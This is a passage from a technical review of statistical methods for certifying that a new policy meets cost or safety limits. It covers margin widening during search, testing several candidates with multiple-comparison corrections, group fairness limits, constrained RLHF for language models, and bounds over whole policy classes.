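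Now suppose that selection makes the candidate's estimated cost 0.025 lower than its true cost. This bias equals one standard error of the search estimate and is about what picking the best of four equally good, unrelated policies would produce. A candidate right at the plain rule's limit then has a true cost of 0.191 and an 11% chance of passing, while one at the doubled rule's limit has a true cost of 0.158 and a 66% chance. The last column of the table uses a bias of 0.063, the bias from picking the best of 100 such policies.

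| Margin used in the search | Highest search-data cost accepted | Chance of passing, no bias | Chance of passing, bias of 0.025 | Chance of passing, bias of 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.166 | 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Doubled | 0.133 | 95% | 66% | 8% |
| Tripled | 0.099 | over 99.9% | 98% | 59% |

Doubling is therefore not always enough. It also works less well when the search data are a small share of the logs, because the extra margin depends on the size of the test data, while the selection bias depends on the size of the search data. If the same 1,000 logs were split into 200 for the search and 800 for the test, and the bias were one standard error, a candidate chosen under the doubled rule would have a 36% chance of passing instead of 66%.

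### What a wider margin changes

Widening the margin in the search does not affect the validity of the test, which uses its own margin. In the table's worst case, the candidate's true cost is 0.229, which is over the limit, and the test almost always rejects it. The multiplier only affects which policy reaches the test, which in turn affects the pass rate and the quality of the policies that pass. The analyst has to choose the multiplier before the test, because trying again with a wider margin after a failure would be a second test on the same logs.

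Too much widening rules out good policies. In the example, a policy with a true cost of 0.15 would pass the test 79% of the time. Its search estimate satisfies the plain rule 74% of the time but the doubled rule only 24%. If that policy saved more lives than the lower-cost ones, the hospital would usually end up with a worse policy under the doubled rule.

UMass Amherst's tutorial *Coding Environment Setup* gives a small example of how the margin increases error. In its artificial problem, the algorithm fits a line to 5,000 points and should make the average squared error as small as possible, but not below 1.25. The best line would have an error of 1, so the goal and the limit conflict. The line that the algorithm returned has a true error of about 1.34, and the excess over 1.25 is mostly due to the margin.

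An extreme margin can also make the search ignore performance. If no policy satisfies the widened rule, every policy gets the penalty score, which depends only on the predicted bounds. The search then returns the policy with the smallest total excess over the limits, however badly it performs. That policy may well pass the test, which is less strict than the widened rule. The hospital would then receive a certificate for a very cautious policy of little use.

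### Staying close to the old policy

Thomas and colleagues dealt with overfitting in 2015 by limiting how far the candidate could move from the existing policy, π₀. Their search considers only mixed policies of the form

μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|s),

where α is between 0 and 1. If π₀ takes an action 40% of the time and α = 0.5, the mixed policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

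Mixing limits how closely the search can fit noise and makes the importance weights less extreme. In the earlier example of 20 choices between two equally likely actions, a deterministic candidate could give a log a weight of about a million. Mixing it with the behavior policy at α = 0.5 lowers the largest possible weight to about 3,300, and α = 0.1 lowers it to below 7. The estimates become much more stable, but the new policy still behaves like the old one much of the time, so it cannot improve as much.

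The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, without using the test data. It divides the search data into up to 20 parts. For each value of α, it leaves out one part, finds the best mixed policy on the others and scores that policy on the part it left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the scores. Then it searches again on all the search data, using the value of α with the best average. A policy that looked good only because of noise will usually score badly on logs that the search did not use, so small data sets tend to lead to cautious values of α.

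This change produced the drop from 900 logs to 400 on Mountain Car, but Thomas and colleagues mention the result without plotting it, so its reliability is hard to judge. They found that the change helped mainly when logs were scarce. In an algorithm that repeatedly collects new logs and improves the policy, they used cross-validation only until the first improvement, because continuing took much more computation and helped little.

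Unlike doubling, cross-validation adjusts the amount of caution to the data. But it has to repeat the whole search for every part and every value of α, which would take a great deal of computation if each search meant training a large neural network.

### Weighing the gain by the chance of passing

A pass-or-fail prediction doesn't distinguish a policy that barely satisfies the rule from one that satisfies it easily. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the probability that a policy will pass. It studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff, and requires a new cutoff to do better than the existing one. The search multiplies each cutoff's estimated gain by its estimated chance of passing and picks the cutoff with the highest product.

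At δ = 0.05, the estimated chance of passing is

Φ(estimated gain / standard error − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the standard error is the one expected on the test data.

Suppose cutoff A has an estimated gain of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, and cutoff B has an estimated gain of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. Both have predicted lower bounds above zero, so the 2015 rule chooses A for its larger estimated gain. But A has a 51% chance of passing the test, which makes its expected gain 0.025. B has a 99% chance and an expected gain of 0.040, so the new rule chooses B.

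These probabilities are still too high, because the formula treats the estimated gain as the true one. Cho and colleagues used 20% of the data for the search, so the gain estimated there has twice the standard error of the gain estimated on the test data. Allowing for that extra noise would lower B's chance from 99% to about 85%, before any correction for selection. They acknowledge that the estimated chances are too optimistic when the search set is small, and respond mainly by testing several cutoffs, which the next section covers.

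With a single cutoff and δ = 0.05, their method passed more than twice as often on two simulated problems as the 2015 method with a t-test. On data from a French experiment with job seekers, it passed about 50% more often. Some of the improvement comes from a better test, which combines importance weights with predicted outcomes to reduce noise. Both the search rule and the test changed, so the comparison does not show how much the search rule contributed.

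A second split within the search data can reduce the optimism. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of grouping the cases that an AI system handles so that as many as possible receive a certificate of accuracy. Planning the groups with the true error rates raised the certified share of cases by 15.7 percentage points over a simple grouping that balanced the amount of data in each group. Planning with estimated error rates raised it by only 0.5 points. Building several groupings on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another raised it by 6 points, but by only about 2 points over a stronger baseline that put the groups in random order before balancing them. The certificates were valid with all three methods because they came from separate data.

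### Limits that apply to groups

The number of test logs is harder to predict when a limit concerns only some people. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presented RobinHood, an algorithm for one-step decisions such as loan approvals. A bank might require that its policy wrongly reject men and women at similar rates. RobinHood bounds each group's rate and combines them into a bound on the difference.

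Like the tutorial, RobinHood doubles the margins during the search. It also predicts how many relevant logs the test will have by scaling up the number in the search data. If 80 of 400 search logs concern women who would have repaid a loan, the estimate is about 120 such logs among 600 test logs. Calculating the predicted margin from all 600 would make it less than half as wide as it should be.

Combining the bounds makes the test even more conservative. If each group's rate has a margin of h, RobinHood uses a margin of 2h for their difference, although the errors are independent and about 1.4h would be enough at the same confidence level. The search then doubles the 2h margin.

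This caution matters less as data accumulate. Metevier and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the probability of returning a policy approaches 1 with more data if some policy stays strictly within the limits. The proof still holds with doubled margins because they also shrink to zero. It does not establish how many logs a bank would need.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's search method and strict guarantee make it hard to use on large, high-dimensional data sets and might lead to severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The search method, CMA-ES, is indeed impractical for a neural network with billions of parameters because it learns only from the scores of the policies it tries.

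### Pessimistic training for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to language models. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the starting state, and the whole response is a single action. A separate cost model, trained on people's judgments about which of two responses is more harmful, gives each response a cost. A reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness measures performance. Importance weighting is unnecessary because the candidate can generate its own responses to the test prompts.

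During training, the constraint is

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ L, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n_T,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch. The term with n_T is the doubled margin from the tutorial. The other term allows for the noise in estimating costs from small batches. Chittepu and colleagues justify the extra width by the repeated comparisons made during training, but they chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

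Training reduces the score by λ times the amount by which the left-hand side exceeds L. It cannot use a sudden penalty of −100,000, because the optimizer relies on how small changes to the model affect the score. The value of λ rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the left-hand side is below L, which automatically adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harm.

With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the resulting constraint is far stricter than the test, because training uses a margin at least 24 times as wide. The test's margin is 0.02 standard deviations, whereas K is about 0.97 if B is the 32 responses that each processor handled at a time, or about 0.50 if B is the 128 responses across all four processors.

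With such a large K, making an unusually harmless response even more harmless can increase the penalty, because it lowers the average cost but increases the spread. According to the formula, this happens once the response's cost is more than 1/K standard deviations below the average. That threshold is about one standard deviation if K is 0.97 and about two if K is 0.50. With the test's own margin it would be about 49, which no response would reach.

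In 30 trials with a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate data set. Thirty trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% allowed, but these trials were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. As in the insulin example, the results are little evidence that the test rejects bad candidates, because no bad candidate reached it.

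Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost without a margin or a final test. The researchers trained one Llama 3.2-3B model per method at each of five cost limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the pessimistic method met −9 and −12. A wider margin should have this effect, though one trial per limit is weak evidence.

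The pessimism did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, an AI judge found the new method's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It found them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) also combines policy optimization with a final test, for policies learned from people's preferences. Its method guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the initial one, and was tested on simulated control tasks.

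Chittepu and colleagues' certificate covers the average score from the cost model, which may differ from the actual harm. The score's zero point is also arbitrary, because the cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgments equally well. Safe RLHF added training terms to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out. A cost limit of zero therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of harm, and a user would have to check how people rate responses with different scores before choosing a limit.

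## The case for testing several candidates on held-out data

Even a search that carefully predicts the test result uses only a small, noisy part of the logs, often a fifth. Cho and colleagues warn that a single candidate picked this way is highly unstable, since slightly different search logs might have produced another one. Testing the runner-up too gives the hospital a second chance to find a good policy, but each test has to be stricter because a bad policy also gets a second chance to pass.

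Suppose the search has narrowed the choice to four unrelated dosing rules. One has a true cost three test-data standard errors below the limit, and the other three are just over the limit. The search data are a quarter the size of the test data, so estimates from them are twice as noisy. If the hospital tests only the rule with the lowest estimated cost in the search data, it picks the good rule about 70% of the time. The good rule then passes at δ = 0.05 with probability 91%, so the hospital certifies it 64% of the time. If the hospital instead tests all four rules at δ/4 each, the good rule passes 78% of the time.

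The benefit depends on how much data there is. With a quarter as many logs, the two figures are 21% and 23%, because even the good rule seldom passes. With four times as many logs, they are 96% and nearly 100%, because the search rarely picks the wrong rule.

Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, found a similar benefit for classifiers. They trained 100 versions of a regression model, then tested either the best one or several of the best on 50 to 150 held-out cases. Testing several led to slightly better final models, despite the correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage shrank as the samples grew.

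### The union bound and its price

The simplest correction divides δ equally among the K candidates. To see why this works, treat the search data as fixed, as in the proof for a single candidate. The list of K policies is then fixed too. Suppose m of them exceed the cost limit. If each test has an error rate of δ/K, then

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ sum over the m bad policies of P(policy passes) ≤ m · δ/K ≤ δ.

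The first step is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds even when the events are dependent, so all K tests can use the same test logs.

The guarantee covers the whole list at once, so an analyst can choose any policy that passes, and can even use the test data to choose. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about tuning the settings of prediction models, which it treats as multiple hypothesis testing. The chosen policy's estimated cost will still tend to be too low because of the winner's curse, but its corrected upper bound remains valid.

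The table shows the effect of testing several candidates at δ = 0.05. The critical value is the number of standard errors that the bound adds to the estimate. The last column shows the test logs needed to give a good policy an 80% chance of passing, relative to a single test.

| Candidates tested (K) | Error rate per test | Critical value | Test logs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 1 |
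| 10 | 0.005 | 2.576 | 1.9 times as many |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.291 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.891 | 3.6 times as many |

The critical value rises quickly with the first few candidates and then more slowly. Going from 1 candidate to 10 adds 0.93, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.60. With the exact bound of Thomas and colleagues, testing 100 candidates instead of one raises the main part of the margin from 2.7 to 4.1 standard errors. The term that depends on the threshold c grows by a larger factor, to 2.25 times its size with one candidate.

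These critical values assume normally distributed estimates, which is less accurate far out in the tails. A test at an error rate of 0.00005 depends on how often an average is almost four standard errors from its true value, which is hard to know when a few logs have enormous weights. Converting costs to returns before weighting them, as described earlier, usually keeps this error conservative.

### Three cheaper corrections

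The union bound is often stricter than necessary. Suppose a hospital tests four dosing rules, from A, the most cautious, to D, the boldest. On the test data, their estimated costs are 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.2 standard errors below the limit. Their p-values, meaning the smallest error rates at which they would pass, are 0.0047, 0.0139, 0.0359 and 0.115. The union bound requires each p-value to be at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so only A passes.

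Holm's step-down method (1979) starts at the same threshold, comparing the smallest p-value with δ/K. It then compares the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the example, A passes at 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and B passes at 0.05/3 = 0.0167. C fails because its p-value of 0.0359 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025.

This is valid because, if m policies on the list are over the limit, at most K − m good ones can pass before the first bad one does. The threshold for that first bad policy is therefore at most δ/m. A false certificate requires at least one of the m bad policies to have a p-value no larger than δ/m, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most m · δ/m = δ.

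Holm's method certifies every policy that the union bound does, and sometimes more, with no extra assumptions. But its first threshold is the same δ/K, so it certifies none when the union bound certifies none. It can therefore give the hospital more certified policies to choose from without raising the pass rate.

In fixed-sequence testing, the analyst orders the policies before seeing the test data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. If the hospital starts with the most cautious rule, D fails at 0.05 but A, B and C pass, the same three that would pass with no correction.

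The proof resembles the earlier one for a policy that must meet several limits. A false certificate can occur only if the first policy in the order to exceed the limit passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The policies after it do not affect this bound.

How well this works depends on the order of the tests. If the hospital had started with D, the first test would have failed and the hospital would have certified nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the method when the analyst knows in advance which settings are likely to be safe, and in their experiments it was much more powerful than the union bound. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the method to decide how many items to recommend, starting with short lists that are almost certain to meet the error limit and lengthening them until a test fails.

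Policies sometimes have a natural order too. The mixed policies in the previous section follow a new policy with probability α and the existing policy otherwise. For one-step decisions, their expected cost changes linearly with α. If the existing policy is well under the cost limit and the new one might exceed it, the hospital can start with a small α and raise it until a test fails.

An analyst who doesn't know where in the order the good policies are can start testing at several places and divide δ among the starting points. With 20 starting points in a list of 1,000 policies, each test has a critical value of 2.807, instead of the 3.891 required when δ is divided among all 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme by Bretz, Maurer and others, which gives larger shares of δ to the most promising policies. When a policy passes, its share goes to related policies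 that have not passed. Holm's method and fixed-sequence testing are special cases of this scheme.

The third correction, called a sup-t band, uses the correlation between the estimates of similar policies. The analyst estimates the correlations from the test data and simulates thousands of sets of normally distributed errors with those correlations. The analyst then sets the critical value c so that the largest standardized error exceeds it in only 5% of the sets. If the estimates for every pair of the four rules have a correlation of 0.9, c is about 1.93, compared with 2.24 for the union bound, so A and B pass.

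| Correction | Standard in the example | Rules certified |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | p-value at most 0.0125 | A |
| Holm | p-value at most 0.0125, then 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 | A, B |
| Fixed sequence, cautious rules first | p-value at most 0.05 until the first failure | A, B, C |
| Sup-t band, correlation 0.9 | at least 1.93 standard errors below the limit | A, B |

Unlike Holm's method, the sup-t band lowers the threshold for the first success. The reduction grows with the number of policies. For 100 policies with correlations of 0.9, the critical value c is about 2.37 instead of 3.29. According to *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026), Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2019) proved that no valid band using the same multiplier for every estimate has a smaller critical value. But the method is approximate because it relies on normal errors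 and estimated correlations.

A breast-cancer example from Rink and Brannath shows how much correlation can matter. Their classifiers had an error rate of about 4% on 175 test cases. When they tested only the best one, the 95% upper bound on its error rate was 7.1%. When they tested six, a correction that ignored the correlations raised the bound to 8.7%, while one that accounted for them raised it to only 7.2%.

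### Choosing several cutoffs and testing them together

CSPI-MT, Cho and colleagues' method for improving on an existing cutoff, tests several new cutoffs with a sup-t band. The test directly estimates the difference between each new cutoff and the existing one, so its margin also covers the uncertainty about the existing policy.

The previous section described how the single-cutoff version makes its choice. The full method uses the search data to build a list:

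1. Start with the cutoff that has the highest estimated chance of passing.
2. Keep as possible additions only the cutoffs whose estimated gains are at least as large.
3. Sort these by how strongly their estimates correlate with that of the first cutoff, with the strongest first.
4. Go through them in order. For each one, calculate the critical value that the longer list would need, and add the cutoff only if every cutoff on the list would still be predicted to pass.

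The first cutoff is the safe choice, and the later ones might give a larger gain. The last step stops the list from getting so long that the correction would make the safe choice fail. The procedure's running time grows linearly with the number of cutoffs, whereas checking every possible list would take exponential time.

Testing several candidates requires only a small correction when their estimates are highly correlated. Suppose scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the existing policy treats everyone. A cutoff of −1.5 changes the treatment of the lowest 12.5% of people, and a cutoff of −1.4 changes it for the lowest 15%. These groups mostly overlap, so the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.91. Adding the second cutoff raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 1.79, while the union bound would raise it to 1.96.

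The test then calculates a lower bound on each cutoff's gain:

lower bound = estimated gain − c · σ̂/√n_T

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the individual contributions to the estimated gain, n_T is the size of the test data, and c is the positive critical value from 10,000 simulated sets of errors. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts a negative quantile, which would add the margin instead of subtracting it.) A cutoff passes if its lower bound is above zero. If several pass, the method returns the one with the largest estimated gain on all the data.

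At δ = 0.05, CSPI-MT more than doubled the 2015 method's pass rate on the two simulated problems and raised it by 50% on the French data. The single-cutoff version improved on the 2015 method by about as much, so testing several cutoffs cannot explain most of the improvement. The French experiment compared public and private job counseling for 33,797 unemployed people. Cho and colleagues used age as the score and employment within six months as the outcome.

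The extra cutoffs helped most on the second simulated problem. There, the treatment harms people with scores below −1.5, helps those above 1.5, and on average does nothing for those in between. The existing policy treats everyone, so every cutoff from −1.5 to 1.5 has the same true gain, which comes from no longer treating the people who are harmed. But a cutoff of 1 also withholds treatment from many people for whom it makes no difference on average, and this makes its estimated gain about 2.4 times as noisy as the estimate for −1.5. In a small search set, a noisy cutoff like this can easily appear to have the largest gain and then fail the test. Because CSPI-MT tests several cutoffs, it is more likely to include one near −1.5.

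Cho and colleagues also checked the error rate on a problem where the existing policy, treating no one, was the best available. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain and adopting it without a test led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. CSPI-MT's error rate stayed below every limit they tried, from 1% to 20%. The check is demanding because cutoffs that treat very few people are only slightly worse than treating no one.

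Cho and colleagues' comparison with exact bounds is less informative. The exact version of the 2015 method never certified a new cutoff in the first three problems, but they ran it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives huge margins, instead of the truncated bound that Thomas and colleagues had designed to avoid them.

### Candidates that depart from the old policy by different amounts

A list can also include bold and cautious versions of the same policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates such a list with a learning method that can abstain. The method uses half of the search data to find the policy with the best estimated value and others that do almost as well. On the other half, it evaluates versions of those policies that abstain wherever they disagree with the best one, adding a small bonus to the score for each abstention.

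The existing policy then decides wherever the new one abstains, so a larger bonus produces a candidate closer to the existing policy. Sawarni and colleagues use five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20. They test the resulting candidates one after another, each at δ/5 with a critical value of 2.326, and return the first that does better than the existing policy.

This procedure looks like fixed-sequence testing, but it continues after a failure, so it has to divide δ among the tests. Testing the most cautious candidate first and stopping at the first failure would let each test use the full 0.05. This would certify more policies only if cautious candidates pass more easily. They may not, because a policy that rarely departs from the old one has a less noisy estimate but also a smaller gain to detect.

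In more than 2,000 simulated runs at δ = 0.05, the method returned a policy worse than the existing one in at most 5% of cases. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than either choosing a single candidate by its estimated value or using the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer, choosing a single candidate did better. A stricter test may be one reason, but the abstaining method also splits its search data in half, which hurts most when data are scarce. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

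### Certifying a floor for language models

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses Holm's method to choose among 24 ways of running a language model. These combine six open models with two sets of instructions and two settings for how randomly the model picks words. Three other language models score each response from 0 to 100, with a deduction when they disagree.

The certificate concerns bad responses rather than the average. It gives a floor that the score falls below at most 10% of the time, or equivalently a ceiling on cost that at least 90% of responses stay within. This distinction matters here because the configuration with the highest average score, 82.4, ranked only 18th by 10th percentile, at 49.6. The configuration that StepCOPS usually selected had an average of 78.6 and a 10th percentile of 65.1.

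The method first scores responses to 4,000 prompts and proposes a floor for each configuration at its 7.5th percentile, slightly below the level to be certified. It then tests each floor on 2,500 fresh prompts. If a floor is too high, at least 10% of the test scores, or about 250, should fall below it. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few scores below the floor as the test found, or fewer, if the true share were exactly 10%. The binomial distribution gives this probability exactly, so the test avoids the inaccuracy of normal approximations far out in the tails.

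Shihab and colleagues give an example in which Holm's method changes the result. The union bound requires a p-value of at most 0.05/24 = 0.00208, which nine configurations met. The tenth had a p-value of 0.00289, low enough for Holm's tenth threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.00333. That configuration had 209 scores below its proposed floor of 62.4. Its floor was the highest of any configuration that passed, so it was selected.

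Over 500 trials, Holm's method certified an average of 10.8 configurations, compared with 7.4 for the union bound, and its best certified floor was 1.5 points higher. It returned no configuration in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for the union bound. Holm's method certifies nothing whenever the union bound certifies nothing, so this improvement must come from another rule in StepCOPS, which rejects the winner if its floor is below a preset minimum. In 96% of trials, every certified floor was correct, in line with the 95% guarantee.

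As when choosing a single candidate, proposing higher floors in the search can raise the average certified floor, but the method then more often returns nothing. When Shihab and colleagues proposed floors at the 9th percentile, the average certified floor rose from 62.4 to 63.0, but the method returned nothing in 12.6% of trials. At the 5th percentile, it returned nothing in 0.6% of trials, but the average floor fell to 59.7.

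The guarantee covers the judges' score, not the harm a response might do. When Shihab and colleagues compared the judges with the benchmarks' own labels, the judges passed about 5% of the responses they should have failed. Rewording a refusal without changing its meaning moved the combined score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases. More test prompts would make the certified floor more precise but would not fix these errors.

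### Dividing the error rate among policies and patients

A certificate for a medical policy may need to cover particular groups of patients as well as the whole population. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, study policies that use a medical image to choose an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. They want to limit how often a severe case gets a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma patient.

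Each policy has one test of whether its set of possible diagnoses usually includes the right one, and G tests of harmful actions, one for all severe cases and the rest for particular diseases. With M policies and an overall error rate of ε, each test gets

ε / [M(1 + G)].

Li and Yu allow a policy to receive a certificate for severe cases as a whole while failing for one disease. Each certificate is a separate claim that could be false, so the total error rate ε has to be divided by the number of groups. If a policy had to pass every test, each test could use the full ε.

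The experiment on chest X-rays of COVID-19 and other lung conditions included 2,394 policies with five tests each, or 11,970 tests in all. With ε = 0.05, each test had an error rate η of about 0.000004. If a policy takes no harmful actions on n severe cases, the upper bound on its harmful-action rate is 1 − η^(1/n). Certifying a rate below 1% would therefore take at least 1,233 severe cases, compared with 459 for a single policy with the same five tests. Testing 2,394 times as many policies requires only 2.7 times as many severe cases, but the test data had 366, too few for either.

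Dropping the claims about individual diseases would help more than shortening the list further could. If a single policy only had to pass the diagnosis test and the overall harm test, both tests could be run at the 0.05 level, and the policy would need 299 cases without an error. It would still have failed at the 1% limit, because the best policies made two or more errors on the 366 cases. At a 5% limit, the full list of 2,394 did produce a certified policy.

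A shorter list can also leave out the best policy. Li and Yu ranked the policies on separate data and kept only the highest-ranked ones. The policy selected from the shortest lists made four harmful errors on the test data, while the one selected from lists of 250 or more made two. Yet the second policy had a higher upper bound on a list of 250 (4.0%) than the first had as the only candidate (3.1%), because the correction for the longer list outweighed the difference in observed errors.

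Sometimes there is too little data to certify a policy even without correcting for multiple comparisons. For squamous-cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the selected policy made no harmful errors on 42 test cases. Li and Yu refused to certify it for these patients at a 5% limit because the corrected upper bound was 21.6%. A single uncorrected test would also have missed the limit, with a bound of 6.9%.

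### What a longer list costs

Every candidate added to the list makes the test harder for the good ones to pass. In the opening example, the good dosing rule had a 78% chance of passing when it was one of four candidates. If the hospital adds six rules that have no chance of passing, the good rule's chance falls to 66%. It is 64% with 12 rules, the same as with a single candidate, and 39% with 100. Holm's method does not help, because the good rule still has to pass at the first threshold.

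Correlation between candidates reduces both the correction needed for testing several of them and the benefit of doing so. Two nearly identical cutoffs need little correction, but if the first fails, the second will probably fail too. A very different policy offers a real second chance but requires almost the full union-bound correction. The best policies to add are those that the search data cannot rank reliably and that differ enough for the choice to matter. Policies that the search data already show to be poor should stay off the list.

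The analyst must also fix the list of candidates before looking at the test results. The analyst may use the search data to choose the candidates and their number, as Cho and colleagues do. Li and Yu fix their list before seeing any test outcomes and warn that adding candidates after a failure would need a new proof. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, enforce a similar requirement in a method for deciding which training updates a language model should receive. They record every candidate rule's decisions on the test data before attaching the correct answers.

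Suppose ten dosing rules fail, and the analyst then studies the test patients with the highest costs and designs an eleventh rule that treats them differently. Dividing δ by 11 does not make the next test valid, because the analyst fitted the new rule to the test data. Different test data would have led to a different eleventh rule, so the correction has to cover every rule the analyst might have designed, which for a flexible search could be the entire policy class.

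## The case for bounding every policy on all the logs

A correction can cover the entire policy class if the analyst fixes the class before looking at the logs. Suppose every policy in the class has an upper bound on its cost, and all of these bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst can then use all the logs to choose a policy from the class by any method. The chosen policy's bound still holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because it is one of the bounds that hold together.

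Bounding every policy on all the logs removes several restrictions of the earlier approaches. The analyst can compute the certificate during the search and look for the best-performing policy with U(π) ≤ L, instead of predicting whether a candidate will pass a test. The deployed policy is trained on all the logs instead of a fifth of them. If a search fails, the analyst can use the same logs again with another optimizer or goal without weakening the guarantee, because the bounds already cover every policy in the class. However, the bounds need a wider margin than the earlier approaches do.

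### Finite classes

Let costs lie between 0 and 1, and let M be the largest weight that any policy in the class can give a log. The weighted returns wᵢ(1 − Cᵢ) then lie between 0 and M. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

U(π) = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − Cᵢ) + M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

which falls below the true cost with probability at most δ. For a class of K policies, the union bound again requires an error rate of δ/K for each, so the margin becomes

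M · √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).

The formula is the same as for a list of K candidates on held-out data, but K now counts every policy that the search could have returned, which may be enormous. K appears only inside a logarithm under a square root, so the margin grows slowly with K. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 logs of a single choice between two doses, and its doctors chose each dose half the time, so that M = 2. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.024 for one policy, 0.058 for a million policies and 0.078 for a trillion. To get the same margin for a million policies as for one, the hospital would need 5.6 times as many logs.

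The K policies don't have to get equal shares of δ. The analyst can give each policy a weight p(π), with weights that add up to at most 1, and use an error rate of p(π) · δ for that policy. The chances of failure still add up to at most δ, and the margin for π becomes

M · √([ln(1/p(π)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n).

Suppose the hospital expects the winner to be one of ten rules close to current practice. It gives those ten half of δ and divides the other half equally among the remaining 999,990. An equal split would give every rule a margin of 0.058. The new weights reduce the margin to 0.035 for the ten favored rules and raise it to 0.059 for the others, so a wrong guess widens the winner's margin by only about 0.001. But the analyst must choose the weights before seeing the logs. Otherwise she could give all of δ to the winner, and its margin would not account for the search.

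Unequal weights also work for an infinite list of policies, because the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. A natural choice is to give simpler policies more weight.

### Choosing among three policies

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, use the finite-class argument to choose among three policies. They calculate a lower bound on each policy's return at an error rate of δ/3 and select the policy with the highest bound.

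Their bound uses the self-normalized estimator. To correct for actions missing from the logs, they multiply the estimated return by a factor of at most 1, calculated from the two policies' known probabilities. In the earlier example of a hospital that had never given a high dose, the factor would be about 0.5, which raises the estimated cost from 0 to the correct 0.5. The proof assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation.

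On an artificial problem with five actions, this method chose the best policy in all ten trials at each of three data sizes. One competing bound was too wide to select any policy at any size, and another was too wide with 5,000 logs but not with 10,000. On eight real data sets, the method's average reward was 0.90 or 0.91, while choosing the policy with the best estimate, with no margin, gave averages from 0.21 to 0.91. These averages come from ten trials each and vary a lot, but the method's were consistently high.

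On two data sets, every bound was useless at δ = 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ to 0.05. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but a hospital that raised δ after a failed certification would lose its guarantee. They also allow the three policies to have been trained on the logged data. If the same logs are then used to compute the bounds, dividing δ by three is not enough, for the same reason that dividing it by 11 could not cover the eleventh dosing rule in the previous section.

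### Infinite classes

A rule with an adjustable dosing threshold defines an infinite class of policies, so dividing δ equally among them would leave nothing for each. But rules with nearly the same threshold treat nearly all patients alike. The analyst can therefore choose a finite set of policies such that every policy in the class behaves almost like one of them, divide δ among that set, and add a small allowance to the bounds for the difference. The size of the smallest such set is called the covering number, N.

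Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used this idea to bound every policy in an infinite class. Their margin is

√(18 · V · D / n) + 15 · M · D / (n − 1), where D = ln(10N/δ).

V is the sample variance of the policy's weighted returns, and M is now a cap on the weights. Including V makes the margin narrow for policies close to the behavior policy and wide for policies that often take actions the behavior policy rarely takes.

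However, the constants are large. With 10,000 logs, a cap of 10 and a covering number of a million, the second term alone is 0.29, when the worst possible cost is 1. Calculating the covering number is also impractical, even for simple policy classes. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore replaced the margin with λ · √(V/n) and chose λ by validation on other data. The resulting objective is useful for training because it penalizes policies with noisy estimates, but it no longer provides a certified bound on a policy's cost.

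### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the covering number by certifying a randomized policy. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The search returns a probability distribution Q over deterministic rules, and the policy π_Q acts by drawing a rule from Q and following it. The analyst also fixes a distribution P over the same rules, called the prior, before seeing the logs. The charge for searching is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P:

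KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over rules θ drawn from Q.

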